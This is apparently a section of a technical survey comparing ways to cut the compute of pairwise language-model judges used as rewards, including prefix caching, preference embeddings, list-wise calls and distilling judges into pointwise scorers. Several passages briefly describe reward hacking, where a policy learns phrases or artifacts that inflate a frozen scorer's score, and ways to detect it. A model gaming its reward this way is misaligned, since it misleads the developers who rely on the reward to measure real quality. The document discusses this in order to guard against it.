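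As the group grows, individual rewards from a sparse tournament become less precise relative to those from a round-robin. A round-robin's standard error for an evenly matched response shrinks from 0.19 with eight responses to 0.06 with 64, because each response meets more opponents. In a seeded knockout, half the group has only two comparisons, however large the group is. Comparing a new response with three live opponents also places it much more coarsely in a group of 64 than in a group of eight, since its result against the median still leaves it among about 30 others.

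That may not harm training much, because an update based on 64 responses depends less on any one reward. Before paying for a training run, a developer can cheaply check how well the sparse and full rankings agree. They could run a full round-robin on a few hundred saved groups, then replay each sparse scheme using the stored verdicts, with no further judge calls. This would show how often a scheme misplaces good responses and whether it favors a particular style.

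## Encoding once: cached verdicts, cached prefixes, embeddings and list-wise calls

A developer can try to avoid repeating computation across comparisons instead of skipping some of them. In a round-robin of eight responses judged in both orders, the judge reads each response 14 times. Storing verdicts or intermediate results removes some of this repetition, but the computation still grows with the square of the group size. Two other designs read each response only once, so their input grows linearly. One turns each response into a short vector and compares the vectors, and the other puts the whole group into a single call. Both change how the model compares responses, so they can also change the verdicts.

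### Cached verdicts

The simplest kind of reuse is to store each verdict and look it up if the same pair comes up again. This helps only if a method compares some pairs more than once. A round-robin, a single knockout and a merge sort never do. Bubblesort does, because it compares neighbors on repeated passes through a list, and many neighbors are the same as in the previous pass.

Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, measured how many model calls caching saves when language models rerank search results. For each query, a model had to find the ten most relevant of 100 passages by comparing them in pairs. Caching cut Bubblesort's calls by an average of 46% and left the ranking unchanged. With one small model on one test set, calls fell from 844 to 388. Heapsort, which never repeats a comparison, needed 231 for the same task.

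Bubblesort ranked passages better than Heapsort on one set of queries, scoring 0.447 against 0.332. But the keyword search that supplied the starting order scored 0.442 on its own, so Bubblesort's advantage may just come from leaving more of that order in place.

Wisznia and colleagues also recommend Quicksort, which compares many passages with one "pivot" passage. These comparisons don't depend on each other, so a processor can run them in batches. With batches of up to 128, Quicksort ran 5.5 times as fast as Heapsort. Batching doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, though. The researchers count a batch as one call, but the model still judges every pair in it.

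Each reinforcement learning step produces new responses, so caching verdicts can help only when the same pair is compared more than once within a step. The four random brackets in *Tournament-GRPO* contain 28 matches, but with a judge that makes no mistakes they involve only about 17 different pairs on average, because the best responses keep meeting. A cache would save the other 11 or so calls. But if the judge's errors vary from call to call, the repeated matches act as extra votes, which a cache would discard.

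### Cached prefixes

A developer can also reuse part of the judge's work on a new pair. Each layer of a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which the model uses to retrieve information from that token when it processes later ones. In most language models, a token can attend only to the tokens before it, so its keys and values depend only on the text up to that point. Inputs that begin with the same tokens therefore produce the same keys and values for those tokens, and serving software can store them once in a key-value cache, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

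The input for a comparison is the prompt, then the first response, then the second. The judge can reuse its cached entries for the prompt in every comparison, and those for a response whenever that response comes first. It has to process the second response again in each comparison, because those entries depend on the response before it. Prefix caching doesn't help an encoder like PairRanker's, because every token attends to every other, so even the entries for the prompt depend on both responses.

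For N responses of s tokens each, a prompt of p tokens and both orders, caching reduces the input that the judge must process from N(N−1)(p + 2s) tokens to

p + Ns + N(N−1)s = p + N²s.

With eight responses of 1,000 tokens and a prompt of 200, the total falls from 123,200 tokens to 64,200, of which the second responses account for 56,000. This saves about half the tokens, but the total still grows quadratically with the number of responses. For 64 responses, the judge processes 4.1 million tokens instead of 8.9 million.

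The saving is much larger when the prompt is long and the responses are short. To compare eight 200-token summaries of a 10,000-token document, the judge processes 22,800 tokens with caching and 582,400 without it. A long list of grading criteria also adds little computation if it comes before the responses.

Caching does not reduce the text that the judge writes, and cached tokens still cost something. *As Expected?* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, bases its cost estimates on a cached input token costing a fifth as much as an uncached one, and an output token costing eight times as much as an uncached input token. With these weights, caching cuts the input cost of the eight-response example by 38%. If the judge also writes 500 tokens per call, the total cost falls by only 14%.

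Sharing a prefix also saves memory, which allows larger batches. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a small graphics card, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation* calculates that at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit in memory, or 139 if they share 90% of their text. Comparisons that share a short prompt and one long response overlap by only about half, so roughly twice as many would fit as with no sharing. It also helps to run all comparisons with the same first response together, before the system clears the shared prefix from memory to make room.

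The speed-up from caching depends on how much text the requests share. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured anything from no gain to more than five times the throughput. Turning the cache on also changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts. The output would be the same in exact arithmetic, so the likely cause is rounding differences that change one word and then everything after it. A differently worded explanation can still lead to the same verdict, but it would be sensible to check how many verdicts change on close pairs.

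Prefix caching works best when every comparison uses the same reference response. If the reference comes first, the judge processes the prompt and the reference once, then each candidate once. For eight candidates, each compared in one order, this takes 1,200 + 8,000 = 9,200 tokens instead of 17,600. A pointwise scorer with a cached prompt would process 8,200. Quicksort allows the same kind of saving because each partitioning step compares the other responses with a single pivot.

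Judging in the other order as well would add 16,000 tokens, because each candidate would then come before the reference. One order may be enough. If the judge gives a fixed bonus to whichever response comes first, always putting the reference first lowers every candidate's margin by the same amount. This doesn't change a ranking by probability, but it makes the reference harder to beat when verdicts are win-or-lose.

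### Joining separately encoded responses

A further step is to process each response once, on its own, and join the stored entries to make the input for any comparison, which would take only N encodings. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* on a judge that reads four candidate answers together, picks one and gives a final answer of its own. They mainly used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and checked how often it picked the same candidate as when it processed the whole input normally.

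Adjusting the stored entries only for their new positions produced picks that matched those from normal processing on 24% to 31% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random picks would match on 25%. A more careful method, which corrects the stored entries and recomputes candidates when the correction looks unreliable, reused only 30% to 67% of the candidates. Its agreement with normal processing still ranged from 22% to 88% across three benchmarks.

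To find out why, Liang and colleagues processed the MMLU inputs normally but stopped each candidate's tokens from attending to earlier candidates. The judge could still attend to all four candidates when it wrote its verdict, but it made the same pick as under normal processing only 22% to 32% of the time. Its final-answer accuracy changed by less than two points in three of the four settings, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss the problem. Accuracy can stay stable because several candidates often share an answer and the judge can also work out the answer itself.

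These results are a strong reason not to give separately encoded responses to a judge that learned to read them together. However, low agreement does not necessarily mean worse picks, since several candidates may be equally good.

### Preference embeddings

A developer can instead train a model to compare responses that it has encoded separately. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* with their General Preference Model (GPM). A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a vector of 2k numbers, arranged as k pairs (a, b). The score of response i over response j is

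s_ij = sum over l = 1, …, k of λ_l × (b_il × a_jl − a_il × b_jl),

and the probability that i wins is σ(s_ij). The weights λ_l depend only on the prompt. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so GPM has no order bias and needs only one order. If k = 1, λ = 1, every a is 1 and b is a response's score r, the formula reduces to r_i − r_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

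A two-dimensional example shows how these vectors can represent a cycle. Suppose k = 1 and each vector has length 1, so that it is an arrow at some angle θ, with a = cos θ and b = sin θ. The formula becomes

s_ij = λ × sin(θ_i − θ_j).

If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C and, going around the circle, C is 120° ahead of A. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so with λ = 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. If all the arrows lie within a half-circle, the response that is further ahead is always more likely to win, so there can be no cycle.

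GPM encodes each of the N responses only once because a response's vector doesn't depend on its opponent. For 64 responses, the language model runs 64 times. The 2,016 comparisons then take about 18,000 multiplications with k = 3, while processing a single token with a 2-billion-parameter model takes billions. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically with N, but they add negligible computation.

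Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2N numbers can reproduce any table of margins among N responses. The proof shows that such vectors exist, but not that a model can compute them from each response alone. Their trained models used at most eight numbers per response.

On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, GPM with the best vector size averaged 82.3% accuracy using a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on the same data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%. On artificial three-way cycles, GPM predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley–Terry scorer got 50% to 63% right. No pointwise scorer could exceed 67% on these cycles, because any fixed order gets at most two of the three preferences right.

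Those cycles are a weak test of how GPM would handle real preferences. Zhang and colleagues built them by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example from honesty to helpfulness, and tested GPM on its training data, though in different pairings. The results show that GPM can store a cycle, but not that it can predict a judge's cycles among new responses.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare GPM with a joint-input model, so how much accuracy it loses is unknown. It loses information because, like a pointwise scorer, it must detect a small mistake without a second response for comparison, and then represent the mistake's importance in a few numbers.

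GPM can therefore still represent cycles, but it loses side-by-side reading, the main reason to spend extra compute on joint input. That seems a poor choice for judges that rarely produce cycles. But reading responses together does not guarantee a better model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), preference labels from a small joint-input model produced worse results than labels from a Bradley–Terry scorer in the same training method.

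### Embeddings as rewards

Zhang and colleagues also used GPM to train Llama 3 8B with SPPO, which raises the probability of responses with high win rates. After three rounds with 2-billion-parameter reward models, the model trained with GPM beat GPT-4 Turbo 45.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the one trained with a Bradley–Terry scorer. After correction for length, the win rates were 36.1% with GPM and 40.0% with the scorer. The order also reversed with larger reward models, so much of GPM's apparent gain evidently came from longer answers.

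Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined GPM with GRPO in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* and got much better results. For each group of eight responses, a frozen GPM produces the vectors in one batch. The method treats each of the k pairs of numbers as a separate dimension of quality. In each dimension, it averages a response's scores against the other seven and standardizes those averages within the group. It then adds up the k results, weighted by λ_l, to get the response's advantage. If the differences between responses concentrate in one dimension during training, a controller reduces that dimension's weight and limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

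With 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same preferences, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry scorer. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens instead of 1,893. It also scored higher on the other three benchmarks, including MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69).

The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of this gain. With k = 1, which is enough for a cycle, the win rate was only 44.2%. Using three dimensions raised it to 56.5%. Standardizing all the dimensions together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and turning off the controller lowered it by 3.7.

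Part of the gap also reflects timing, because Umer and colleagues report results after the third epoch, when the model trained with the Bradley–Terry scorer had already passed its peak. They used one base model and one set of preference data for the reward models, and did not test a joint-input judge as the reward. Standardizing each dimension separately also magnifies noise in any dimension where the responses hardly differ.

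### One call for the whole group

A list-wise judge reads the prompt and all N responses in a single call, then ranks or scores them. Unlike GPM, it can compare the responses directly. It reads p + Ns tokens and writes its reasoning once. The table compares the input each method processes for a 200-token prompt and 1,000-token responses. The last three rows assume the system processes the prompt only once.

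| Method | Calls, N = 8 | Input tokens, N = 8 | Calls, N = 64 | Input tokens, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin, both orders | 56 | 123,200 | 4,032 | 8,870,400 |
| Same, with cached prefixes | 56 | 64,200 | 4,032 | 4,096,200 |
| Reference first, one order | 8 | 9,200 | 64 | 65,200 |
| Preference embeddings | 8 | 8,200 | 64 | 64,200 |
| One list-wise call | 1 | 8,200 | 1 | 64,200 |

A list-wise judge's attention computation still grows with the square of the input length, because every token attends to all earlier ones. This is a small part of the total computation at a few thousand tokens, but it becomes significant for very long lists.

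A ranking is easy to convert into rewards. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives the best response a reward of 1, the worst −1, and the others evenly spaced values in between. After GRPO's standardization, these rewards produce the same advantages as ArenaRL's ranks.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter list-wise judge that reads a written principle, such as "correctness matters more than length", together with the prompt and the responses. It then reasons, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them all. The training data were about 4,000 lists, with reference rankings based on agreement among four large language models.

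The judge scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can recognize the correct response despite differences in style. The best joint-input judge in the comparison, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9%. RM-Bench measures preferences between two responses, so this result is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks a larger group.

Yu and colleagues' own benchmark is more relevant, because its 1,002 lists average eight or nine responses. Their judge put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 71.4% for the best pointwise scorer. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models that supplied the reference rankings. Yu and colleagues left joint-input judges out of this test because comparing every pair would have taken too much computation, so their results don't show how a list-wise call compares with a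 round-robin.

A version trained on pairs instead of lists was less accurate, at 73.2%. This suggests that a judge needs training on lists to rank them well, and that a good pairwise judge will not necessarily be good at it.

### Long lists and position bias

Input length is the first limit on list-wise judging. Yu and colleagues capped training inputs at 2,048 tokens, which leaves less than 256 tokens per response in a list of eight. Eight responses of 1,000 tokens each would be about four times that cap, and eight full reasoning traces of 80,000 tokens each would total 640,000. *LongRM* (2025), which studies reward models on long inputs, tested rankings of only two to four responses.

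Lists with many items are also difficult, even when each item is short. *Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models on sorting sets of 100 texts, such as product reviews by rating. Asking for the whole order in one call gave very poor results. A version of Quicksort that used the model only for pairwise comparisons offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model that scored each text separately. These models had no special training in ranking lists, so a trained list-wise judge might do better.

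Position bias is harder to remove from a list than from a pair. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) notes that list-wise judges tend to favor items near the beginning. But the direction can vary. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested on multiple-choice answers, and one model strongly favored the last option. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), a language model ranked films, and a measure of its consistency across different input orders fell from 0.67 for lists of 10 to 0.47 for lists of 30.

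Two calls cover both orders of a pair, but eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so developers usually average the results over a few random orders. They can also rotate the list so that each response appears once in every position, which cancels any fixed bonus for a position. For eight responses, this takes eight calls. It uses 64,200 input tokens, as many as a round-robin with cached prefixes, but the judge writes its reasoning eight times instead of 56.

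## Distilling the comparisons into a pointwise scorer

Every method so far, except preference embeddings, runs the judge on each new group of responses. A developer can instead run the comparisons once and train a pointwise scorer, which needs less compute, to reproduce them. This is called distillation. The joint-input model, or teacher, labels a set of pairs, and the scorer, or student, learns from those labels. The student then does all the scoring, so a group of eight responses takes eight scorer calls and no comparisons.

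The student can lose accuracy for three reasons. One score per response cannot express every pattern of preferences, the student reads each response without seeing the others, and the responses it scores change as the policy trains.

### Training the student

Suppose the teacher prefers y_i to y_j with probability p. The student, r(x, y), learns by reducing

−[p log σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − p) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

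This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's probability in place of a person's choice. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(r_i − r_j) = p, so the best score gap is 1.39 when p = 0.8. With a hard label (p = 1), no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even after their order is right.

Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a pointwise judge of generated images. Their first reward rose with the gap between the preferred and rejected images' scores, and the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. Such a scorer would hardly separate two good responses. Soft labels avoid the problem, but a judge that reasons before giving its verdict often gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the developer may have to average several verdicts per pair to get a useful p.

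The other possible target is the win rate. The developer runs a round-robin on each training group and fits r(x, y) to each response's share of wins. Within one complete round-robin, the two targets imply the same ranking, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores order responses by mean win rate. But with 100,000 comparisons, the logistic loss can use one pair from each of 100,000 prompts, while round-robins in groups of eight would cover only about 3,570 prompts. A win rate also depends on the other responses in the group, which the student doesn't receive as input, so this variation adds noise to the target. However, a win rate against the policy's own responses is exactly the reward that a round-robin supplies in reinforcement learning.

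Distillation also deals with order bias using fairly little compute. The student scores each response alone, so its scores can't depend on presentation order. The teacher can judge each pair just once, in a random order, because a large training set averages out most of the resulting noise.

The student's output can be short. *InfluMatch* (2026), a system that matches influencers to marketing briefs, uses the log-probability that a small language model answers "Yes" as the score, so each call produces a single token.

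### When the labels pay for themselves

A round-robin over eight responses takes 28 comparisons, so 100,000 labelled comparisons cost as much as the round-robins of about 3,570 groups. The student also has to be paid for. Let L be the number of labelled comparisons, T the cost of training the student and c the cost of one scorer call, with T and c measured in comparisons. Distillation breaks even after

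(L + T) / (N(N−1)/2 − Nc)

groups. If a scorer call costs half as much as a comparison, the figure for eight responses rises from 3,570 to about 4,170 groups, and training that costs as much as 20,000 comparisons would raise it to 5,000.

A long training run reaches 5,000 groups early. Zhou and colleagues' runs had 60 groups of eight per step for 1,500 steps, so they would reach that number after about 83 steps. With larger groups, the student makes up for the compute spent on labels sooner. Ignoring the student's own compute, 100,000 comparisons are enough for full round-robins in about 833 groups of 16, or about 50 groups of 64.

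Using a round-robin as the baseline favors distillation, though. A seeded knockout takes only 14 comparisons for eight responses, so a student that replaces one must score about 7,140 groups, twice as many, to save as much compute as the labels used. That figure excludes the student's own compute.

### What one score per response cannot express

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Equal scores fit these preferences best, because raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B and worsen the one for C against A by the same amount. The student therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, no matter how much data it has.

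Singh and Davidov state the general rule that any complete table of margins splits in exactly one way into score differences and a cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so changing the scores cannot reproduce any of the cyclic part. Each response's score is its total margin over the others divided by N, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the margins. For the cycle above, every score is zero and the whole table is cyclic.

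In the four-response example without a cycle, using log-odds as the margins gives scores of 0.15 for A, 0.85 for B, −0.30 for C and −0.70 for D.

| Pair | Teacher's margin | Part that scores express | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.90 |
| A over C | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| A over D | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.65 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| B over D | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
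| C over D | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The cyclic part accounts for a quarter of the sum of squared margins and is large enough to reverse the verdict on A and B. The low cycle rates measured for many judges are therefore only partly reassuring. Singh and Davidov give an example with three items whose scores are one point apart. Adding a cyclic part of size β changes the margins from 1, 1 and 2 to 1 + β, 1 + β and 2 − β, and a cycle appears only when β is above 2. With β = 1, the top item beats the second by 2 points and the third by only 1, the reverse of what the scores predict, but a count of cycles would not detect this.

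How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the round-robin. A developer who wants the mean win rate may lose nothing. All three responses in the 0.7 cycle win half their comparisons, so equal scores are the correct rewards. But a developer who wants the response that wins its head-to-head comparisons, which is A in the table, does lose information.

It also appears in reinforcement learning when the policy's mix of responses changes. If A grows to half of the policy's output in the 0.7 cycle, with B and C at a quarter each, C's win rate against the policy rises to 55% and B's falls to 45%. A new round-robin would then score C highest, while the frozen student would still give all three the same score.

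### Reading one response at a time

The student also has to detect flaws without a second response for comparison. The cleanest way to measure how much this hurts accuracy is to train a pointwise and a joint-input model on the same labels from the same starting point. Experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found that pointwise and joint-input models were about equally accurate. They trained both from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 50,000 to 120,000 human-labelled preferences in each of three fields. The pointwise and joint-input models were 69.4% and 69.2% accurate on creative writing, 84.8% and 84.6% on mathematics, and 69.4% and 69.6% on code.

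Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a four-point gap in *ReinDriveGen*, on images instead of text. They were training a video generator to produce unusual driving scenes, such as a car spinning in place, and needed a model to judge how realistic the vehicles looked. To get labelled pairs without human raters, they gave the generator guidance for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame, and treated the vehicles made with more guidance as better. In testing, the joint-input model chose the better of two vehicle images 95% of the time, and the pointwise model did so 91% of the time.

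Part of that gap may come from the design of the pointwise model. It limits each score to between 0 and 1 and then applies σ to the difference between two scores, so it cannot predict a preference stronger than σ(1), or about 73%. Nearly every training pair has a clear winner, so a scorer without that limit might have done better.

The joint-input model in this experiment also needs unusually little compute. A large frozen network encodes each image separately, and only a small network on top sees the two encodings together. With 16 candidate videos, the large network runs once per image and the 120 comparisons add very little compute, so there would be hardly any reason to distill the model.

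Zhang and colleagues also used both models as rewards, training for 200 steps on the same five scenarios. Their example images show better shapes, textures and lighting with the joint-input reward, and the pointwise reward sometimes led to artifacts that they attribute to reward hacking. They published no measurements for this comparison. The joint-input reward was a win rate within the group and the pointwise reward was a raw score, so the form of the reward may explain some of the difference. Converting the pointwise scores into win rates within each group would have controlled for this.

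*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison for judges that reason. They trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs. The joint-input version earned a reward for naming the better response. The pointwise version gave each response its own score from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better response scored higher.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better, because they count a joint-input verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. By that measure, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge scores 53.8% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with known answers, and the joint-input judge scores 39.1%. The measure gives the joint-input judge no credit for pairs where its verdict changes with the order, though a coin flip would get half of them right. The table instead averages the joint-input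 judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives the pointwise judge half credit for ties.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, joint-input | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 8B, pointwise | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B, joint-input | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| 70B, pointwise | 71.9% | 68.3% |

The pointwise and pairwise judges perform similarly. Their gaps of two to four points on JudgeBench could be chance, because the benchmark has only 350 pairs. The pointwise judge generates 300 to 400 tokens per call, compared with about 500 for the pairwise judge. Judging eight responses therefore takes roughly 2,800 tokens with the pointwise judge and 28,000 with a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders.

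These tests use pairs that are often easy to tell apart or that have an objectively correct answer. Reading responses side by side should help more when they are similar, such as eight essays from one policy. Hosseini and colleagues' best-of-128 experiment, where the joint-input model led by four points, is closer to that case.

### Pointwise judges trained on pairs

A judge that reasons gives its score as text, so developers usually train it with reinforcement learning instead of the logistic loss. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this using only preference pairs. The judge reads each response in a pair on its own and writes several assessments of it, each ending in a score. An assessment of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an assessment of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's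 average. *IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise judge in a similar way.

Bai and colleagues used a fixed reward to stop their scores from drifting apart. Once an assessment's score exceeds the other image's average by a set margin, the reward stays the same however much the gap widens. With a fixed reward, Jian and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training as the gaps between good and bad responses shrank. They prevented this by setting the reward at 1.2 for a gap of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. A developer should probably watch the distribution of scores during training, since scores can drift too far apart or move too close together.

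Jian and colleagues fine-tuned PaTaRM on written assessments, then trained it on about 21,000 pairs. They compared it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer trained from the same Qwen3 models on the same data. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter versions. The last two rows give the AlpacaEval win rate of the answers each scorer picked from eight candidates.

| Test | Bradley–Terry scorer | PaTaRM | Random pick |
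|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 86.3% | 84.3% | – |
| RM-Bench accuracy | 70.3% | 78.7% | – |
| Best of 8 from Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best of 8 from GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 59.9% | 57.9% |

On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, the scorer that did better on RewardBench was hardly better than chance at choosing among Qwen3-4B's answers. It did much better on IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions. Its picks from the same model followed every instruction on 76.5% of IFEval prompts, compared with 66.5% for random picks and 78.6% for PaTaRM's. RewardBench accuracy did not predict which judge would select better or how much the task would matter, so a developer who distills a judge should test the student on the selection task.

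Using PaTaRM as the reward in training Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's score on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 66.7 to 84.3. Skywork, an existing pointwise scorer, raised it to 78.7, but its base model and training data differ from PaTaRM's. Generating written assessments slows training. With 8-billion-parameter models, a training step took 1,230 seconds with PaTaRM and 987 with an ordinary scorer.

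PaTaRM was trained to score one response at a time, but it judges more accurately on RewardBench when it reads both. When Jian and colleagues gave it both responses at once, with no further training, its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 87.2% to 89.7%.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs mainly improved a judge that could already score images. They fine-tuned the judge on 48,000 scored examples, then trained it on about 4,000 pairs. Training on the pairs raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2% on one set of edited images, and by one to two points on two sets of generated images. On the two sets of generated images, the trained judge gave both images the same score in 12% and 21% of pairs, down from 41% and 57% for the original model.

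They chose pointwise rewards largely because these require less computation. Their training used groups of up to 24 images, and scoring a group of 24 takes 24 scorer calls, while comparing every pair takes 276 comparisons. With this reward, the image generator BAGEL improved from 74.9 to 80.7 on a test of following short prompts. These results show that pairs can be used to train a useful pointwise judge. Neither they nor Jian and colleagues trained a model with a joint-input judge as the reward, so the results don't show how far the pointwise judge falls short of direct comparison.

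### The student against its own teacher

Few studies directly test a distilled scorer against the joint-input model that labelled its data. The best test comes from document search, where distilling comparisons goes back at least to *Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (2023).

In *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to compare pairs of passages that a keyword search had found for each query. They trained much smaller Gemma models on these comparisons to score passages one at a time. For contrast, they also trained the same Gemma models on scores that PaLM 2-L gave each passage separately. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order and nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results.

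| Ranker | Pairs in the right order | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, comparing passages (the teacher) | 87.1% | 76.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, scoring passages separately | 84.6% | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained on all comparisons | 86.2% | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained on 2% of comparisons | 85.6% | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained on separate scores | 82.1% | 69.5 |

The student trained on all comparisons nearly matched its teacher, with 100 calls per query instead of 9,900. It also outperformed PaLM 2-L when the large model scored each passage separately. The comparisons therefore contained information that PaLM 2-L could not provide that way, and a small pointwise model could learn much of it.

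Wu and colleagues describe the result with 2% of the comparisons as comparable to the full set. That is fair for the order of pairs, but the top ten results were three points worse, and best-of-n selection depends on the top of the ranking. When choosing which pairs to label, they also tried giving more weight to passages that a low-compute first ranking placed near the top, which helped when the budget was below 2%.

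The saving in labels is large in any case. Labelling 2% of the pairs takes 198 calls per query. About 158 of the 226 queries in the four test collections were for training, so the labels took roughly 31,000 calls. Comparing every pair would take that many calls for just over three new queries.

They also compared close equivalents of the two training targets by training students on either the individual verdicts or labels based on each passage's total wins in the round-robin. For each of the three students, the share of pairs ordered correctly differed by at most 0.3 points between the two methods. This suggests that a developer may as well use individual pairs, which don't require complete round-robins.

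Each result in the experiment comes from one student, because training was too expensive to repeat. Only about 45 queries were left for testing. A 7-billion-parameter student did worse than either of the 2-billion-parameter ones, which suggests that chance or the training settings affected the results a good deal.

Search is also an easier case than judging a policy's responses. It is often clear whether a passage answers a query without comparing it to other passages, but eight responses from one policy may differ only in details. A policy also keeps producing new kinds of response during training, while the passages stay the same. None of the experiments above ran the equivalent test for language models, which would train the same policy twice, once with the joint-input judge's win rates and once with a student distilled from that judge.

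### Keeping the student current

A student learns from responses that the policy wrote at the start of training. Later responses may be longer, better or in a different style, so the student has to extrapolate to score them. Training also reinforces whatever the student overrates. If the policy produces a phrase that raises the score without improving the response, each update makes that phrase more common, and a frozen student keeps overrating it.

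Close pairs matter most later in training, because a good policy's responses resemble one another. A student trained mostly on easy pairs would be poorly prepared to score close ones. Bai and colleagues sorted their pairs into easy, medium and hard by the gap in scores and sampled from all three.

Fresh labels are the obvious remedy. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which ranks products for online shopping, first trains on judged pairs and then adds pairs drawn from the model's own current output. Two judges from different model families label every pair in both orders, and training uses only the pairs on which all the verdicts agree. This makes the labels cleaner but probably discards many close pairs.

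Fresh labels can take relatively few comparisons. Suppose Zhou and colleagues had distilled their judge with 100,000 comparisons, then run a round-robin on 3 of the 60 groups in every step to update the student. That would add 84 comparisons per step, or 126,000 over 1,500 steps. The total of 226,000 is 9% of the 2.5 million comparisons needed to judge every group. The developer could also use these round-robins to check how well the student still agrees with the judge, and collect more labels when agreement falls.

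A joint-input model can also serve as a check without supplying reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for conversational characters that trains its chat model on pointwise scores but evaluates new versions with both a pointwise and a joint-input model. If the pointwise scores rise and the joint-input win rate doesn't, the chat model has probably learned to exploit the pointwise scorer. However, the pointwise and joint-input models learned from the same preference data, so they may share some weaknesses.

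New labels from the same teacher cannot correct the teacher's biases. When Jian and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 20% of PaTaRM's training labels, its best accuracy rose slightly, so random label errors may do little harm. But a teacher that favors assertive answers makes the same error repeatedly, and the student will learn to treat assertiveness as part of quality.

### Shortlisting, then comparing

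A developer who doesn't fully trust the student can use it to shortlist candidates and use the joint-input model to choose among them. *H2CE* (2026) does this for place search. A pointwise model scores all N candidates, then a joint-input model compares each pair of the top K in both orders, which takes K(K−1) more calls.

| Responses | Shortlist | Scorer calls | Joint-input calls | Round-robin, both orders | Knockout, both orders |
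|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 56 | 14 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 240 | 30 |
| 64 | 4 | 64 | 12 | 4,032 | 126 |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 56 | 4,032 | 126 |

For 64 responses and a shortlist of eight, the hybrid makes fewer than half as many joint-input calls as a knockout and finishes in two stages instead of six rounds.

Running the joint-input model on a shortlist recovers some of what distillation loses, but only among the top-ranked responses. In the four-response example, a well-trained student ranks B first and A second. With a shortlist of two, the joint-input model compares A with B directly and prefers A, the response that beats every other. A full round-robin scored by mean win rate would have returned B. The hybrid can therefore choose a different response from the round-robin even when neither model makes a mistake, because a small shortlist makes its choice depend more on head-to-head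 results.

The joint-input model can't select a response that the student left out of its top K. A developer can choose K by checking, on saved round-robins, how often the student's top K included the winner. The developer needs to repeat this check as the policy changes, because responses that exploit the student could fill the whole shortlist.

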